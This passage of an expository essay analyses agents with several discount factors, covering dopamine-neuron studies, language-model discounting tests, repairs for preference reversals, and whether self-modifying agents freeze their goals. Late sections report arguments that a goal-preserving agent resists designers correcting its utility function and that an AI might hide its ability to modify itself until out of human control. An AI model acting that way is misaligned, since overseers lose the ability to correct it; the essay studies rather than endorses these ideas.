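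Recordings from single neurons give clearer evidence of different discount factors. Dopamine neurons are thought to signal *prediction errors*, the difference between the value an animal expected and the value that new information implies. A neuron's response to a cue for a delayed reward should therefore shrink as the delay grows, at a rate set by that neuron's discount factor. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) used this relationship to measure a discount curve for each of 50 neurons in eight mice. Each of four odours signalled that water would arrive after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds).

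Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay increased. An exponential fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbola. Their discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single neurons, but Masset and colleagues think the result was biased because the study used responses to unannounced rewards as the zero-delay measurement. These responses are typically large, partly because the reward is surprising.

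In a second task, mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and some neurons became more active as the reward approached while others became less active. Masset and colleagues could also explain this with different discount factors. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the two estimates of the discount factor had a rank correlation of 0.45, so the differences between neurons were not just noise, and the factor seems to be at least partly a property of the neuron. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a similar variety in rats, with different time horizons in different parts of the striatum.

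If a mouse averaged these neurons' valuations, it would have a curved discount function. By the variance formula, its one-second factor would rise from 0.56 for the first second to about 0.64 for the next. But the mice in the odour task didn't choose between rewards. Masset and colleagues used the mice's licking in anticipation of the water as a measure of the animals' own discounting, and it was not correlated with the neurons' discount factors.

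The brain might also use values with different discount factors to tell a small reward soon from a large one later, rather than summing them to make choices. The pattern of values across several discount factors can make this distinction, which a single value can't. Masset and colleagues could estimate from the neurons' responses when the water would arrive. In their simulated agents, the values served as information about the situation and did not directly determine behaviour. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for several discount factors in learning, but much weaker evidence for several drives that compete to determine choices. It did not test for a reversal.

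### Language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known discounting test on language models in *Utility Engineering*. They asked each model to choose between $1,000 now and a later payment of half to 30 times that amount, delayed by 1 to 60 months. They then estimated an indifference point for each delay and fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to these points. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential poorly. The hyperbola generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

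This is evidence of a curved discount function, but it can't show that the models have several drives. Mazeika and colleagues didn't fit a mixture, and the table above shows how closely a hyperbola can match one. They also conclude that the larger models give considerable weight to the future, but that weight depends on the curve's steepness as well as its shape. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a reward in five years a weight of 0.016, while an exponential with a monthly factor of 0.99 gives it 0.55.

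The result also covers only some models, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded those whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. The excluded group may be large. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the later payment is larger and less often when the delay is longer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern.

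Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard 27-item questionnaire and found them three to eight times less impatient than people. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, 100 dollars in a month is worth at least 87 dollars now to a model and about 72 to a person. The formula used to calculate k presupposes hyperbolic discounting, so these figures aren't evidence about the shape of the discount curve. The results also depended on whether a model reasoned step by step, which increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but made one with 8 billion more patient.

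A second test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues raises doubts about whether some models' answers express preferences about time. They offered models 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some versions gave a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. The small model Qwen3-4B still picked the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Several more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. An observer who fits a discount curve to the small model's answers may mostly be measuring the effect of option order.

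Prompts can change a model's apparent patience. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later payments when prompted to be future-oriented. Combining answers from prompts that make a model more and less patient could therefore produce a hyperbolic-looking discount curve, as averaging over people with different discount rates can. A model trained on text about hyperbolic discounting may also reproduce the textbook pattern when it recognizes the questions.

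In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) changed the patience of Qwen3-32B by altering its internal activity. They computed the average difference between the model's activity on short-term and long-term answers, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model advised a user whether to take money now or later. The delays ranged from an hour to ten years. Without steering, the later payment had to be 2.67 times as large as the immediate one, on average across delays, for the model to be indifferent. The strongest steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and the strongest steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12.

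The two directions could be a short-range and a long-range drive, but a single adjustable discount factor would also explain the results. Mráz and Shenk caution that the difference may include related features, such as urgency or abstractness. Their averages could also mislead, because the method gives an indifference point even if the model has no clear preference. A model that answered at random would score 10 at every delay.

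All of these experiments use hypothetical payments, and none of the results described here is a reversal. Time doesn't pass for a model between two separate questions, so the observer would have to create the delay within a longer task. The model could rank two rewards that become available at fixed steps, work through the steps, and choose again when the earlier reward arrives. If its first answer is still in view, the model may repeat that answer just to be consistent, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* includes a separate parameter for the tendency to repeat earlier actions. To control for this, the observer could run the task again without asking for the first ranking and compare the final choices.

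## Choosing a repair

A designer who wants an agent with several horizons to stick to its plans can change the discount factors, the weights or the rewards. The work-and-play agent is a convenient test case. It gets 0.5 for a day of play, with a discount factor of 0.5, and 0.3 for a day of work, with a discount factor of 0.9. With reset weights it always plays, for a total of 1.00, although playing once and then always working would total 3.20.

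The designer should first settle why the components have different discount factors. If the different factors only made training easier, replacing them loses nothing the designer cares about. But if they express how much weight each component should give to future rewards, every repair loses some of what the designer intended.

### One discount factor for every drive

The simplest repair is to give all the drives the same discount factor. Their weighted sum then behaves like a single drive, so the agent keeps its plans and needs no memory. Stuart Armstrong (2017) considers this in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a post about a person with a long-term reward and a short-term one. He objects that a common factor leaves the long-run importance of the short-term reward "massively magnified".

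Suppose the designer raises the play drive's discount factor to 0.9. The value of playing forever rises from 1 to 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the value of working forever stays at 3. The agent then plays every day, as the naive agent does, but it now plans to do so.

Lowering the work drive's factor to 0.5 doesn't help, because playing forever is then worth 1 and working forever 0.6. The agent would prefer play under any common factor in this problem, since each day offers 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work. In other problems, a low common factor does harm by stopping the agent from investing. For example, a project that gives the work drive −1 today and 2 in five days has a net value of 0.18 at a factor of 0.9 but −0.94 at 0.5.

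The designer can cancel the magnification by shrinking the reward for play at the same time. If a day of play counts as 0.1, playing forever at a discount factor of 0.9 is worth 1 again, and the agent works every day. But a single day of play now counts for a fifth as much as before, so the agent rejects any one-off day of play worth less than 1.5 on the old scale, whereas the original agent would have accepted anything above 0.3.

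None of this produces a preference reversal, so an agent with a badly chosen common factor passes every test for time consistency. The designer has to compare how often the agent serves each drive before and after the change. A common factor can also make the agent reject plans that score higher for every drive under its original discount factor, so the designer may also want to check for this.

### Carried-over weights

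Pitis's possibility theorem lets the ranking of the agent as a whole depend on history, while each drive's ranking still ignores it. The remaining axioms can then hold together, as long as the weights shift in the right proportions. The simplest update is the carry-over rule:

wᵢ ← wᵢγᵢ

The designer stores the current weights in the state, which adds one number per drive. The combined reward is Markovian again in this enlarged state, so ordinary planning and learning methods apply.

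The theorem fixes the ratios between the weights but not the agent's overall discount factor, γ_Σ. The condition relating old weights to new ones, wᵢγᵢ = γ_Σwᵢ′, holds for any positive γ_Σ if each new weight is wᵢγᵢ/γ_Σ. Here are three choices of γ_Σ for the work-and-play agent, starting from weights of 0.5 each.

| γ_Σ | Play weight on days 0, 1 and 2 | Work weight on days 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
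| 1 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.125 | 0.500, 0.450, 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 0.500, 0.278, 0.154 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 |
| 0.7, then 0.757 | 0.500, 0.357, 0.236 | 0.500, 0.643, 0.764 |

The ratio of the two weights on a given day is the same in every row, so the agent behaves the same way in each. In the last row, the weights always sum to 1. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) uses this form for a social planner. The γ_Σ in that row is the one-step factor of the combined discount function.

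With γ_Σ = 1, both weights shrink towards zero, and after about 7,000 steps double-precision arithmetic rounds even the work drive's weight to zero, leaving the agent indifferent between all its options. It is also easy to discount twice by mistake, by multiplying the weights by γᵢ, as if γ_Σ were 1, and then also discounting the next state's value by 0.9. The work drive's factor effectively becomes 0.81, and its effective horizon falls from 10 steps to about 5. The agent still keeps its plans, so a test for reversals won't catch the error, but it will turn down long projects that it should accept.

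Storing extra information in the state is a common repair, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes it as the main way that reinforcement learning researchers restore time consistency. Some versions are harder to run because the agent has to keep measuring its rewards after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) considers one such case, in which the agent's goal is a non-linear function of several reward totals, so its best action can depend on the rewards it has already received. An agent with carried-over weights doesn't need these measurements, because it updates the weights using only the discount factors. If the discount factors are constant, the agent can calculate the weights from the elapsed time. If they vary from state to state, two routes of the same length can produce different weights, so the agent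 has to store the weights.

Learning is also harder, because the agent must learn how to act for each combination of state and weights. For a finite problem with known rewards and probabilities, the designer can use Carmon and Shwartz's algorithm to find a step N after which the best policy stops changing. The agent then needs one table of actions for each of the first N steps and one for all later steps.

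The most serious drawback is that the short-range drive loses influence. On day 0, the work-and-play agent gives up a day of work for any play worth more than 0.3. On day 10 the play has to be worth more than 107, and on day 20 more than 38,000. Armstrong, who calls this repair freezing the reward, objects that it soon amounts to forgetting the short-term reward. That could be dangerous if the short-range drive were a delivery robot's aversion to collisions, because after ten steps a collision would count for about 1/357 as much relative to deliveries as it did at the start. Giving a drive a short horizon and then carrying the weights over is therefore a poor choice if the drive is meant to matter equally on every day.

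Groups have the same difficulty. Pakhnin describes a planner who divides an economy's output between two people who differ only in their patience. Under the plan that is best at the start, the less patient person's consumption tends to zero, however small the difference in patience. For example, suppose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, both people have equal initial weights, and their discount factors are 0.89 and 0.91. After 100 steps, the less patient person gets about 11 per cent as much as the other.

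Carried-over weights also fail if the agent loses its memory. An agent that restarts every morning with its original weights plays every day, even if its update rule is correct. A fresh copy of an agent that has run for a month will disagree with the original about what to do next.

### Whether the first day should decide

The central objection to full consistency is that an agent's preferences when it starts determine all its later choices. An agent with carried-over weights that starts on Monday plays on Monday and works on Tuesday, while an identical agent that starts on Tuesday plays on Tuesday. They act differently on Tuesday only because they started on different days.

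Economists have met a similar problem when combining the preferences of successive generations. Kenneth Arrow set out conditions for combining many people's rankings into one, such as respecting unanimous preferences. *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* recounts that Ferejohn and Page added a stationarity condition for an endless series of generations and concluded that the first generation must be a dictator. The paper then proves that no rule satisfies all of Ferejohn and Page's conditions. Under a weaker version of stationarity, the only possible rules let the first generation decide, let the second decide where the first is indifferent, and so on.

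These theorems don't apply directly to carried-over weights, which violate stationarity. It also isn't obvious that an agent's later selves would object to these weights. On day 10, an agent with carried-over weights wants to work. We can say it would rather play only if we assume that its real preferences each day are the reset ones. That assumption is more natural for successive users of a program than for Millner and Heal's twins, who are present throughout.

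Lattimore and Hutter's test for consistency requires one fixed list of weights for the dates. The first day's preferences alone don't have to determine that list, and the designer can take later selves into account when drawing it up. Suppose the designer adds up the valuations of every day's self, each with reset weights, and counts each self 0.95 times as much as the one before. On day 2 the play drive's weight is then 0.25 + 0.475 + 0.9025 = 1.63, and the work drive's is 2.57. Play is worth 0.81 and work 0.77, so the agent still plays. From day 3 it works, and it never departs from this plan.

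Counting later selves in this way can make the agent act against a preference that both drives share, because rewards on later days count for more selves. If both drives valued the same reward, this agent would pass up a reward of 1 today for 0.7 tomorrow, although each drive prefers the 1 today.

Pitis's reply to the objection is to give up some consistency in exchange for fairness between the agent's earlier and later selves.

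### Resetting some of the time

As a compromise, the agent can commit for N steps at a time. It makes a plan, follows it for N steps with carried-over weights, then resets the weights and plans again. In the work-and-play problem, it plays on the first day of each period and works on the others. The results below are valued on day 0.

| Days between resets | Total on day 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
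| 2 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| 30 | 3.19 |
| No resets | 3.20 |

Even a two-day commitment recovers about half of what the naive agent loses. With at least nine days between resets, the agent does better than one that always works. This repair requires a counter that restarts with each period, and the short-range drive regains influence at each restart.

Reversals still occur, but only when a reset falls between the plan and the action. On day 9 of a ten-day cycle, the agent plans to work on day 10, but on day 10 it plays. There is no inconsistency between two dates within the same period, so a test has to cover at least one reset.

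The other compromise, which Pitis calls *historical discounting*, lets the influence of earlier preferences fade gradually. A parameter η controls how much of that influence remains, from none at η = 0 to all of it at η = 1. In Pitis's table, the total rises from 2.635 at η = 0 to 3.200 at η = 1. These figures aren't directly comparable with those above because they come from a version of the example with a modified reward for play.

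Suppose the agent in the original problem uses a partial carry-over, where each new weight is η times the carried-over weight plus 1 − η times the original one. If η is two-thirds or less, the agent plays every day and gets 1.00, the same as with a complete reset. At η = 0.7, it plays for two days and then works, which is worth 3.18. If η is above about 0.91, it plays only once and gets the full 3.20.

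This improvement is fragile. With η = 0.7, the play drive's weight soon settles at about 57 per cent of the work drive's. From then on, the agent is equivalent to one with reset weights that cares less about play. If the reward for play rises from 0.5 to 0.6, it goes back to playing every day while planning to work from tomorrow. The designer should test a partial carry-over with a range of rewards, because a value of η that prevents procrastination in one problem may not prevent it in a slightly different one.

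A group can also use a planner with foresight. Pakhnin reports a result by Drugeon and Wigniolle about a planner who gives two people equal weights at every date, foresees the resulting changes of mind and plans around them. If the two people differ only in patience, they consume equal amounts at every date, and their discount factors affect only the group's total consumption. This avoids the impatient person's slide towards zero. Foresight doesn't help a work-and-play agent without memory.

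### Rewriting the short-range drive

Armstrong also suggests ignoring the discount factors and looking at how the agent typically behaves. The designer would choose a new, consistent reward that leads the agent to live much the same life more efficiently. He compares this to how people think about their own weaknesses. A person may want to eliminate a pleasure they regard as a sin, keep a quirk in roughly the same proportion, and slightly reduce an indulgence.

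This repair turns the short-range drive into a long-range preference for occasional pleasure. Suppose the designer wants the agent to play about one day in five. The designer gives both drives a discount factor of 0.9 and changes the reward for play, as Pitis does in his modified example. A day of play is now worth 0.5 if the agent has worked for at least the previous four days, and nothing otherwise. If play on day 0 earns the reward, the agent plays that day, works for four days, plays on day 5, and so on.

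An agent with five-day commitments follows this same schedule, so its total by the original day 0 values is also 2.78. But that agent plans on day 0 to work on day 5 and then changes its mind. The agent with the new reward plans from the start to play on day 5, so it can also put off a day of play until a day when work has little value. It only needs to remember how many days have passed since it last played, up to four.

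The agent's typical behaviour is a poor guide if the inconsistency has already distorted it. The naive agent plays every day, so a reward that reproduced its behaviour would reproduce the problem. The designer has to observe the agent where temptations are rarer, or decide how much play is appropriate, so this repair is less automatic than updating a set of weights.

Several different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, a familiar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The agent above would keep the same schedule if a day of play after four days of work were worth 5 instead of 0.5. But if a day of work came to be worth 0.6, the agent with the smaller reward would stop playing, while the one with the larger reward would keep its schedule. So the designer should test the new reward under conditions unlike those used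 to choose it.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Does the agent keep its plans? | Fairness to later selves | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common discount factor | yes | every day's self has the same preferences | none |
| Carried-over weights | yes | the first day's preferences decide | one number per drive, or a clock if the factors are constant |
| Commitment for N steps | only between resets | a fresh start every N steps | a counter that restarts |
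| Historical discounting | more often as η rises | later selves count for more as η falls | one number per drive |
| Rewritten reward for the short-range drive | yes | depends on how much pleasure the designer allows | whatever the new reward depends on, such as days since the last play |

Carried-over weights are the best choice if the drives belong to the same people throughout and the short-range drive concerns only the first few steps. If new people keep arriving, resetting the weights when they arrive gives them a say but means abandoning some plans. A drive that should matter as much next year as it does today needs a longer horizon, and its reward needs to be rewritten so that the longer horizon doesn't make it dominate the others.

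## Whether self-modification leads to a single horizon

An agent that can rewrite its own program could fix its time inconsistency without a designer. One argument is that an agent with reset weights would switch to carried-over weights and eventually act almost as if it had only its longest horizon. It would then be *reflectively stable*, meaning it would leave its objective and decision rule alone even though it could change them. The argument is mostly right about which successor the agent should want, but it doesn't settle whether the agent would ever build that successor.

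### The argument for freezing

Suppose the agent can replace itself today with any successor, free of charge. It predicts what each candidate would do and adds up the resulting value on its drives, using today's weights. The argument then has three steps:

1. *The best successor maximizes today's sum.* The agent scores every candidate by today's sum, so no candidate can beat one that makes this sum as large as possible.
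2. *That successor has carried-over weights.* No other weights make its later choices always match today's ranking of plans.
3. *The short-range drive fades.* After k steps, the ratio of the short-range drive's weight to the long-range drive's weight is (w_S/w_L)(γ_S/γ_L)ᵏ, which approaches zero.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thinks the first step makes freezing the reward correct by definition, because an agent that designs a new agent should give it the designer's current goals. The third step is Armstrong's own point that freezing the reward is soon equivalent to forgetting the short-range drive.

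How soon depends on the two discount factors. The ratio of the weights halves every ln 2 / ln(γ_L/γ_S) steps.

| Short-range drive's factor | Long-range drive's factor | Steps for the ratio to halve | Steps for it to fall to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 0.89 | 0.91 | 31 | 311 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 7.3 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 77 | 763 |

When one horizon is much longer than the other, the half-life of the short-range drive's influence is a little shorter than that drive's effective horizon. In that case, a drive with an effective horizon of about 100 steps loses most of its influence within a few hundred steps, which may be a tiny part of the agent's life. When the horizons are similar, both drives stay influential for longer, but the one with the shorter horizon still fades.

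### What follows for the long run

The agent has no reason to delete the short-range drive outright. In the work-and-play problem, a successor with carried-over weights is worth 3.20 by today's sum, but one that keeps only the work drive is worth only 3.00 because it misses the first day of play. The agent also has no reason to give both drives a discount factor of 0.9, since the resulting successor would play every day and be worth only 1.00.

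An agent with a single horizon can still have several goals. Suppose it has a third drive, for friendship, with the same factor of 0.9 as the work drive. The weights of these two drives shrink at the same rate, so the agent trades work against friendship a thousand days later exactly as it does today. Only the play drive loses relative weight, and it can still break ties, as in Feinberg and Shwartz's theorem. The rewards also have to be bounded, because if the available play became twice as rewarding every day, its growth would outpace the fall in the play drive's relative weight.

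The conclusion also requires that some drive have the longest horizon. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply the same argument to an agent that discounts hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + t) for a delay of t. They suggest that it would change its discount function to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the modification. In their example, the agent knows on Monday that it will have to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it wants to wait. Without the modification, they are worth 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so it takes the 16. If it modifies itself on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday, so the amounts are still worth 8 and 10 and it waits.

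This agent never settles on a single horizon, because its hyperbolic discount function is a mixture of exponentials in which there is always a more patient drive. The agent's one-step discount factor is 1/2 on the day of the modification and 0.99 after ninety-nine days, and it keeps rising towards 1.

Freezing the starting point of an agent's discounting can even shorten its horizon. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Against Discount Rates* (2008) describes an agent that counts benefits in full for the coming year and at half their value for the next 99 years, and ignores everything later. The commenter expects this agent to fix its starting point at the date of self-modification. If it did so in 2008, it would care about nothing after 2108, whereas without the modification it would always look a hundred years ahead. The agent's discount function drops to exactly zero, so it isn't a sum of exponential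 drives with positive weights, and the argument about the most patient drive doesn't apply.

An agent with finitely many exponentially discounted drives and bounded rewards approaches a single horizon if it freezes its weights. Other time-inconsistent agents may become increasingly patient or stop caring about the future.

### What it means to preserve a goal

The best-known argument about self-modification seems to support the opposite conclusion. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any capable system would protect its *utility function*, which scores how desirable each outcome is. A system is more likely to achieve its goal if its later versions pursue the same goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), another presentation of Omohundro's argument, describes a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers too, because it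 would then play less chess. If agents protect their goals, we might expect an agent with reset weights to protect those weights.

But an agent with reset weights could preserve either its program or its ranking of dated outcomes, such as its preference today for working tomorrow. If it copies its program unchanged, every successor adds up the drives' values from its own present with the original weights. An agent with one discount factor preserves its ranking by copying its program. With several factors and reset weights, the unchanged program produces a different ranking tomorrow. Omohundro's reason for protecting a goal favours preserving the ranking, because a successor that plays tomorrow instead of working doesn't achieve what today's agent wants.

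Omohundro also expected self-improvement to make a system's goals more explicit. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argues that self-improving systems converge on an architecture based on John von Neumann's theory of economic choice. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a system that has to decide between playing chess and checkers. It can clarify these conflicting goals by combining them in one utility function with suitable weights. If the two goals have different discount factors, the system has to decide the weights for every later date as well as for today, and it again has to choose between reset and carried-over weights.

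Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out more precisely which agents preserve their goals. In their model, the agent's action at each step includes a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They consider three ways of valuing the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. Its best move is to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score.
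- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that it will go on following its current policy, whatever it changes. It is indifferent between modifying itself and not doing so, and might damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how a modification would change its later actions. It makes only modifications whose actions are just as good by its original utility function.

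In an example by Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent exploits the bug, but the realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its later self would have no reason to win. The proof for realistic agents covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, whereas Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The guarantee is limited to situations that the agent reaches, so a successor's policy might still prescribe bad actions in situations that it never enters.

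Everitt and colleagues give the agent a single discount factor, so their model doesn't cover an agent with two drives and reset weights, but their distinction between realistic and hedonistic agents can still be applied to it. A realistic version would judge the future by today's sum and foresee that its unmodified successor would play every day, so it would change its program. It would do this for the same reason that the chess-playing agent leaves its utility function alone. A hedonistic version would have no reason to freeze its weights, because it would do better by its own standard if it raised the rewards for both work and play to the maximum.

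Once the agent has frozen its weights, it fits the model. The model allows the utility of an event to depend on the agent's whole history, including how many steps have passed. This covers the frozen sum for work and play, which can be written with one discount factor and rewards that depend on the date. In this model, leaving a utility function unmodified means keeping the same value for each dated event. The theorem then implies that the agent will keep its frozen goal if it can foresee the effects of any change.

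This stability also makes mistakes harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change a badly specified utility function. If the designers of the work-and-play agent decide on day 20 that it should sometimes play, the agent, with its weights frozen, will count almost every day of play as a loss.

An agent can sometimes serve its current goals by changing them, because the change affects how others behave. Self-Aware Systems describes a very poor system that accepts payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that accepts a partial change in its goals to avoid destruction. Miller and Yampolskiy add an agent that gives itself an intrinsic dislike of yielding to blackmail so that others stop threatening it. They argue that a time-inconsistent agent can treat its later selves as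 other agents too, and change their preferences so that their behavior serves its current goals.

They also claim that an agent cannot accept its later self's different choices, because accepting them would mean that it already had the later preferences. This is true if today's sum contains everything the agent cares about. But an agent could also value letting its later selves decide for themselves, just as a parent can disagree with an adult child's spending without wanting to control it. Such an agent would not score successors only by its drives' rewards, so the first step of the freezing argument would fail.

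### Who would pay to be bound, and how much

The naive agent has no reason to freeze its weights, because it expects its later selves to follow today's plan. In the work-and-play problem, it thinks it will get 3.20 whether or not it modifies itself, so it would turn down the modification if making it meant giving up any value. Like the ignorant agent, it wrongly predicts what its later selves will do. But if it can remember its earlier plans, it should doubt that prediction after ten days of unplanned play.

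A sophisticated agent without memory knows that it will play every day. It gets 1.00 if it is unbound and 3.20 if it is bound to its best plan, so it would give up as much as 2.20 to be bound. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that an agent that knows it will be short-sighted for a while may gain by giving up some value to fix its policy in advance. Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier model of an agent that could give up value to make its own preferences time-consistent. They attribute this absence to people's limited ability to change their own preferences.

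An agent that is willing to give up some value to bind itself won't necessarily do so today. Suppose the play drive loses 0.10 on the day the agent binds itself, perhaps because the agent has to spend part of that day rewriting its program. Whichever self does the binding can still play that day and have the work start the next day. Pitis doesn't consider this choice, but his figures are enough to calculate its value.

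| When the agent binds itself | Value of the plan today | Cost as valued today | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3.20 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| Tomorrow | 3.18 | 0.05 | 3.13 |
| In two days | 3.06 | 0.025 | 3.04 |

Today's self would most like tomorrow's self to do the binding. Waiting a day adds a day of play, which lowers the value of the plan by 0.02, but it also halves the penalty for binding because the play drive's discount factor is 0.5. Waiting is therefore better whenever the penalty is above 0.04. If the penalty fell on the work drive instead, waiting would reduce it by only a tenth, so the penalty would have to be above 0.20 for waiting to be better.

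Tomorrow's self faces the same table. If each self waits because it expects the next one to do the binding, the agent never binds itself and gets 1.00. The agent correctly foresees that it will play too much, but is naive about whether it will bind itself.

A fully sophisticated agent that also knows the date avoids endless delay. With a cost of 0.10, each self waits if it expects the next self to bind and otherwise binds at once, so their choices alternate and the delay is at most one day. A higher cost allows longer delays. With a cost of 1, today's self would rather leave the binding to a self up to seven days away than do it now, so the agent might play for eight days before it starts to work. Binding immediately would still give it a net value of 2.20, more than twice what it gets by playing forever.

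Miller and Yampolskiy mention a similar delay in an artificial intelligence that is expanding into space. It might put off modifying itself because the universe is also expanding, and every nanosecond of delay in its own expansion puts some resources permanently out of reach. They suggest that it would wait for some time and then fix its preferences. But if stopping to modify itself would still mean losing many resources, each later self may have the same reason to wait. Whether the delay ends depends on how accurately the agent predicts its later selves.

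Some of Miller and Yampolskiy's other reasons for not modifying concern the agent's circumstances. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function, or it may hide its ability to do so until it is out of human control. It may dislike modifying itself. It may also have other ways to control its later selves, such as leaving them with fewer resources, less information or less intelligence, so that they would rather follow the original plan than risk a bad decision of their own. Miller and Yampolskiy note that this works poorly if the earlier self can't specify what to do in every likely situation. A successor with carried-over weights doesn't need such instructions, because it can work out which action is best by today's sum as each situation arises.

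### When the power arrives

The modification freezes the weights the agent has on the day it makes the change. Two identical work-and-play agents with reset weights will therefore behave differently if they gain the power to modify themselves on different days. An agent that gains it on Monday plays that day and then works, while one that gains it on Thursday plays from Monday to Thursday and then works. The second agent has no reason to use the weights it would have frozen on Monday, so Pitis's complaint that the first day's preferences decide everything applies instead to the preferences on whichever day the agent gains the power.

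In the long run, both agents work every day. The difference between them could still matter for a long time if the components' discount factors were 0.99 and 0.999, because the relative weight of the 0.99 component would take hundreds of steps to become negligible. The difference could also be permanent. If the second agent were fired on Wednesday for not turning up, freezing its weights on Thursday wouldn't get the job back.

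Carried-over weights also depend on a clock. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that time passes at different rates for two observers if one moves close to the speed of light or is near a black hole. A copy of an agent that travelled to another star and back would have experienced less time than the original, so the two might disagree about what to do next. An agent that still partly disagreed with its earlier self's instructions might choose its speed to influence how far its discounting shifts. The same problem can arise without relativity if two copies run on computers of different speeds and each updates its weights after each of its own steps. The copies can avoid this by using a shared calendar that neither can change.

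### Drives as bargainers

So far we have assumed that the agent can impose today's sum on every later day. But if we treat the drives as parties to a contract, the short-range drive might accept a similar arrangement because it places so little value on the distant future.

Suppose the play drive controls days 0, 2, 4 and so on, while the work drive controls the days in between. This split is worth 0.67 to the play drive and 1.42 to the work drive. If they agree that the play drive also gets day 1 and the work drive gets every day from day 2 onwards, the play drive's value rises to 0.75 and the work drive's to 2.43. Both gain because the play drive values day 1 more than all the later days it gives up.

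Whether the drives would make such a deal depends on what each gets without one. With reset weights, the agent already plays every day, which gives the play drive 1.00, the most it can get in this problem. It can't gain from any agreement, so bargaining between the drives can't explain why this agent would freeze its weights. Freezing them would raise the total from 1.00 to 3.20 but reduce the play drive's part to 0.50. The play drive would accept this only in return for something better than ordinary play. Its play from tomorrow onwards is worth 0.5 to it today, so a single treat today worth slightly more than that would be enough.

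The deal also has to hold after the play drive has received its share. On day 2, the play drive has already had its two days of play and would do better if the alternating schedule resumed. On day 0 it would also have preferred to take the extra day and then break the deal, so this is the ordinary temptation to default on a debt rather than a preference reversal. The drives therefore need some way to enforce the deal.

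Economists have studied a similar exchange between people. Robert Becker's 1980 article *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* considers households that differ in patience. Households earn wages and can save by owning capital, but they cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. This result confirms a conjecture that Frank Ramsey made in 1928.

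The ban on borrowing protects the impatient households. If they could pledge their future wages, they would borrow to consume more early on and spend a growing share of their later income on repayments. Their consumption would then fall towards zero, as a less patient person's does under carried-over weights. A drive whose future control can't all be traded away would be more like one of Becker's wage earners. For example, the work-and-play agent could have a rule that reserves every tenth day for the play drive and forbids trading it. The longest horizon would then govern nine days in ten indefinitely, but the play drive would never disappear.

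A deal between successive selves is harder to arrange than one between drives, because the drives are all present at once, while a later self cannot reward an earlier one for what the earlier one has already done. Yudkowsky writes that non-exponential discounting makes people "wage war against" their future selves. His example is someone who pays a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, then pays another dollar in 2009 to reverse the choice. A commenter replies that different goals don't have to lead to a fight, because the selves could bargain or make commitments that a third party enforces. The commenter adds that the 2008 self shouldn't pay if it can foresee the reversal. But if the earlier self can modify itself irreversibly, it can fix the choice before the later self is able to change it.

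### Personal rules

People can't rewrite their preferences so easily, but they can still resist short-range motives. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains much of willpower by *personal rules*, under which a person treats today's choice as a precedent for similar choices later. Someone trying to stop smoking expects that if they smoke today, they will probably also smoke tomorrow and the day after. They therefore compare a whole series of cigarettes with the health benefits of avoiding all of them, rather than just one cigarette with a tiny improvement in health.

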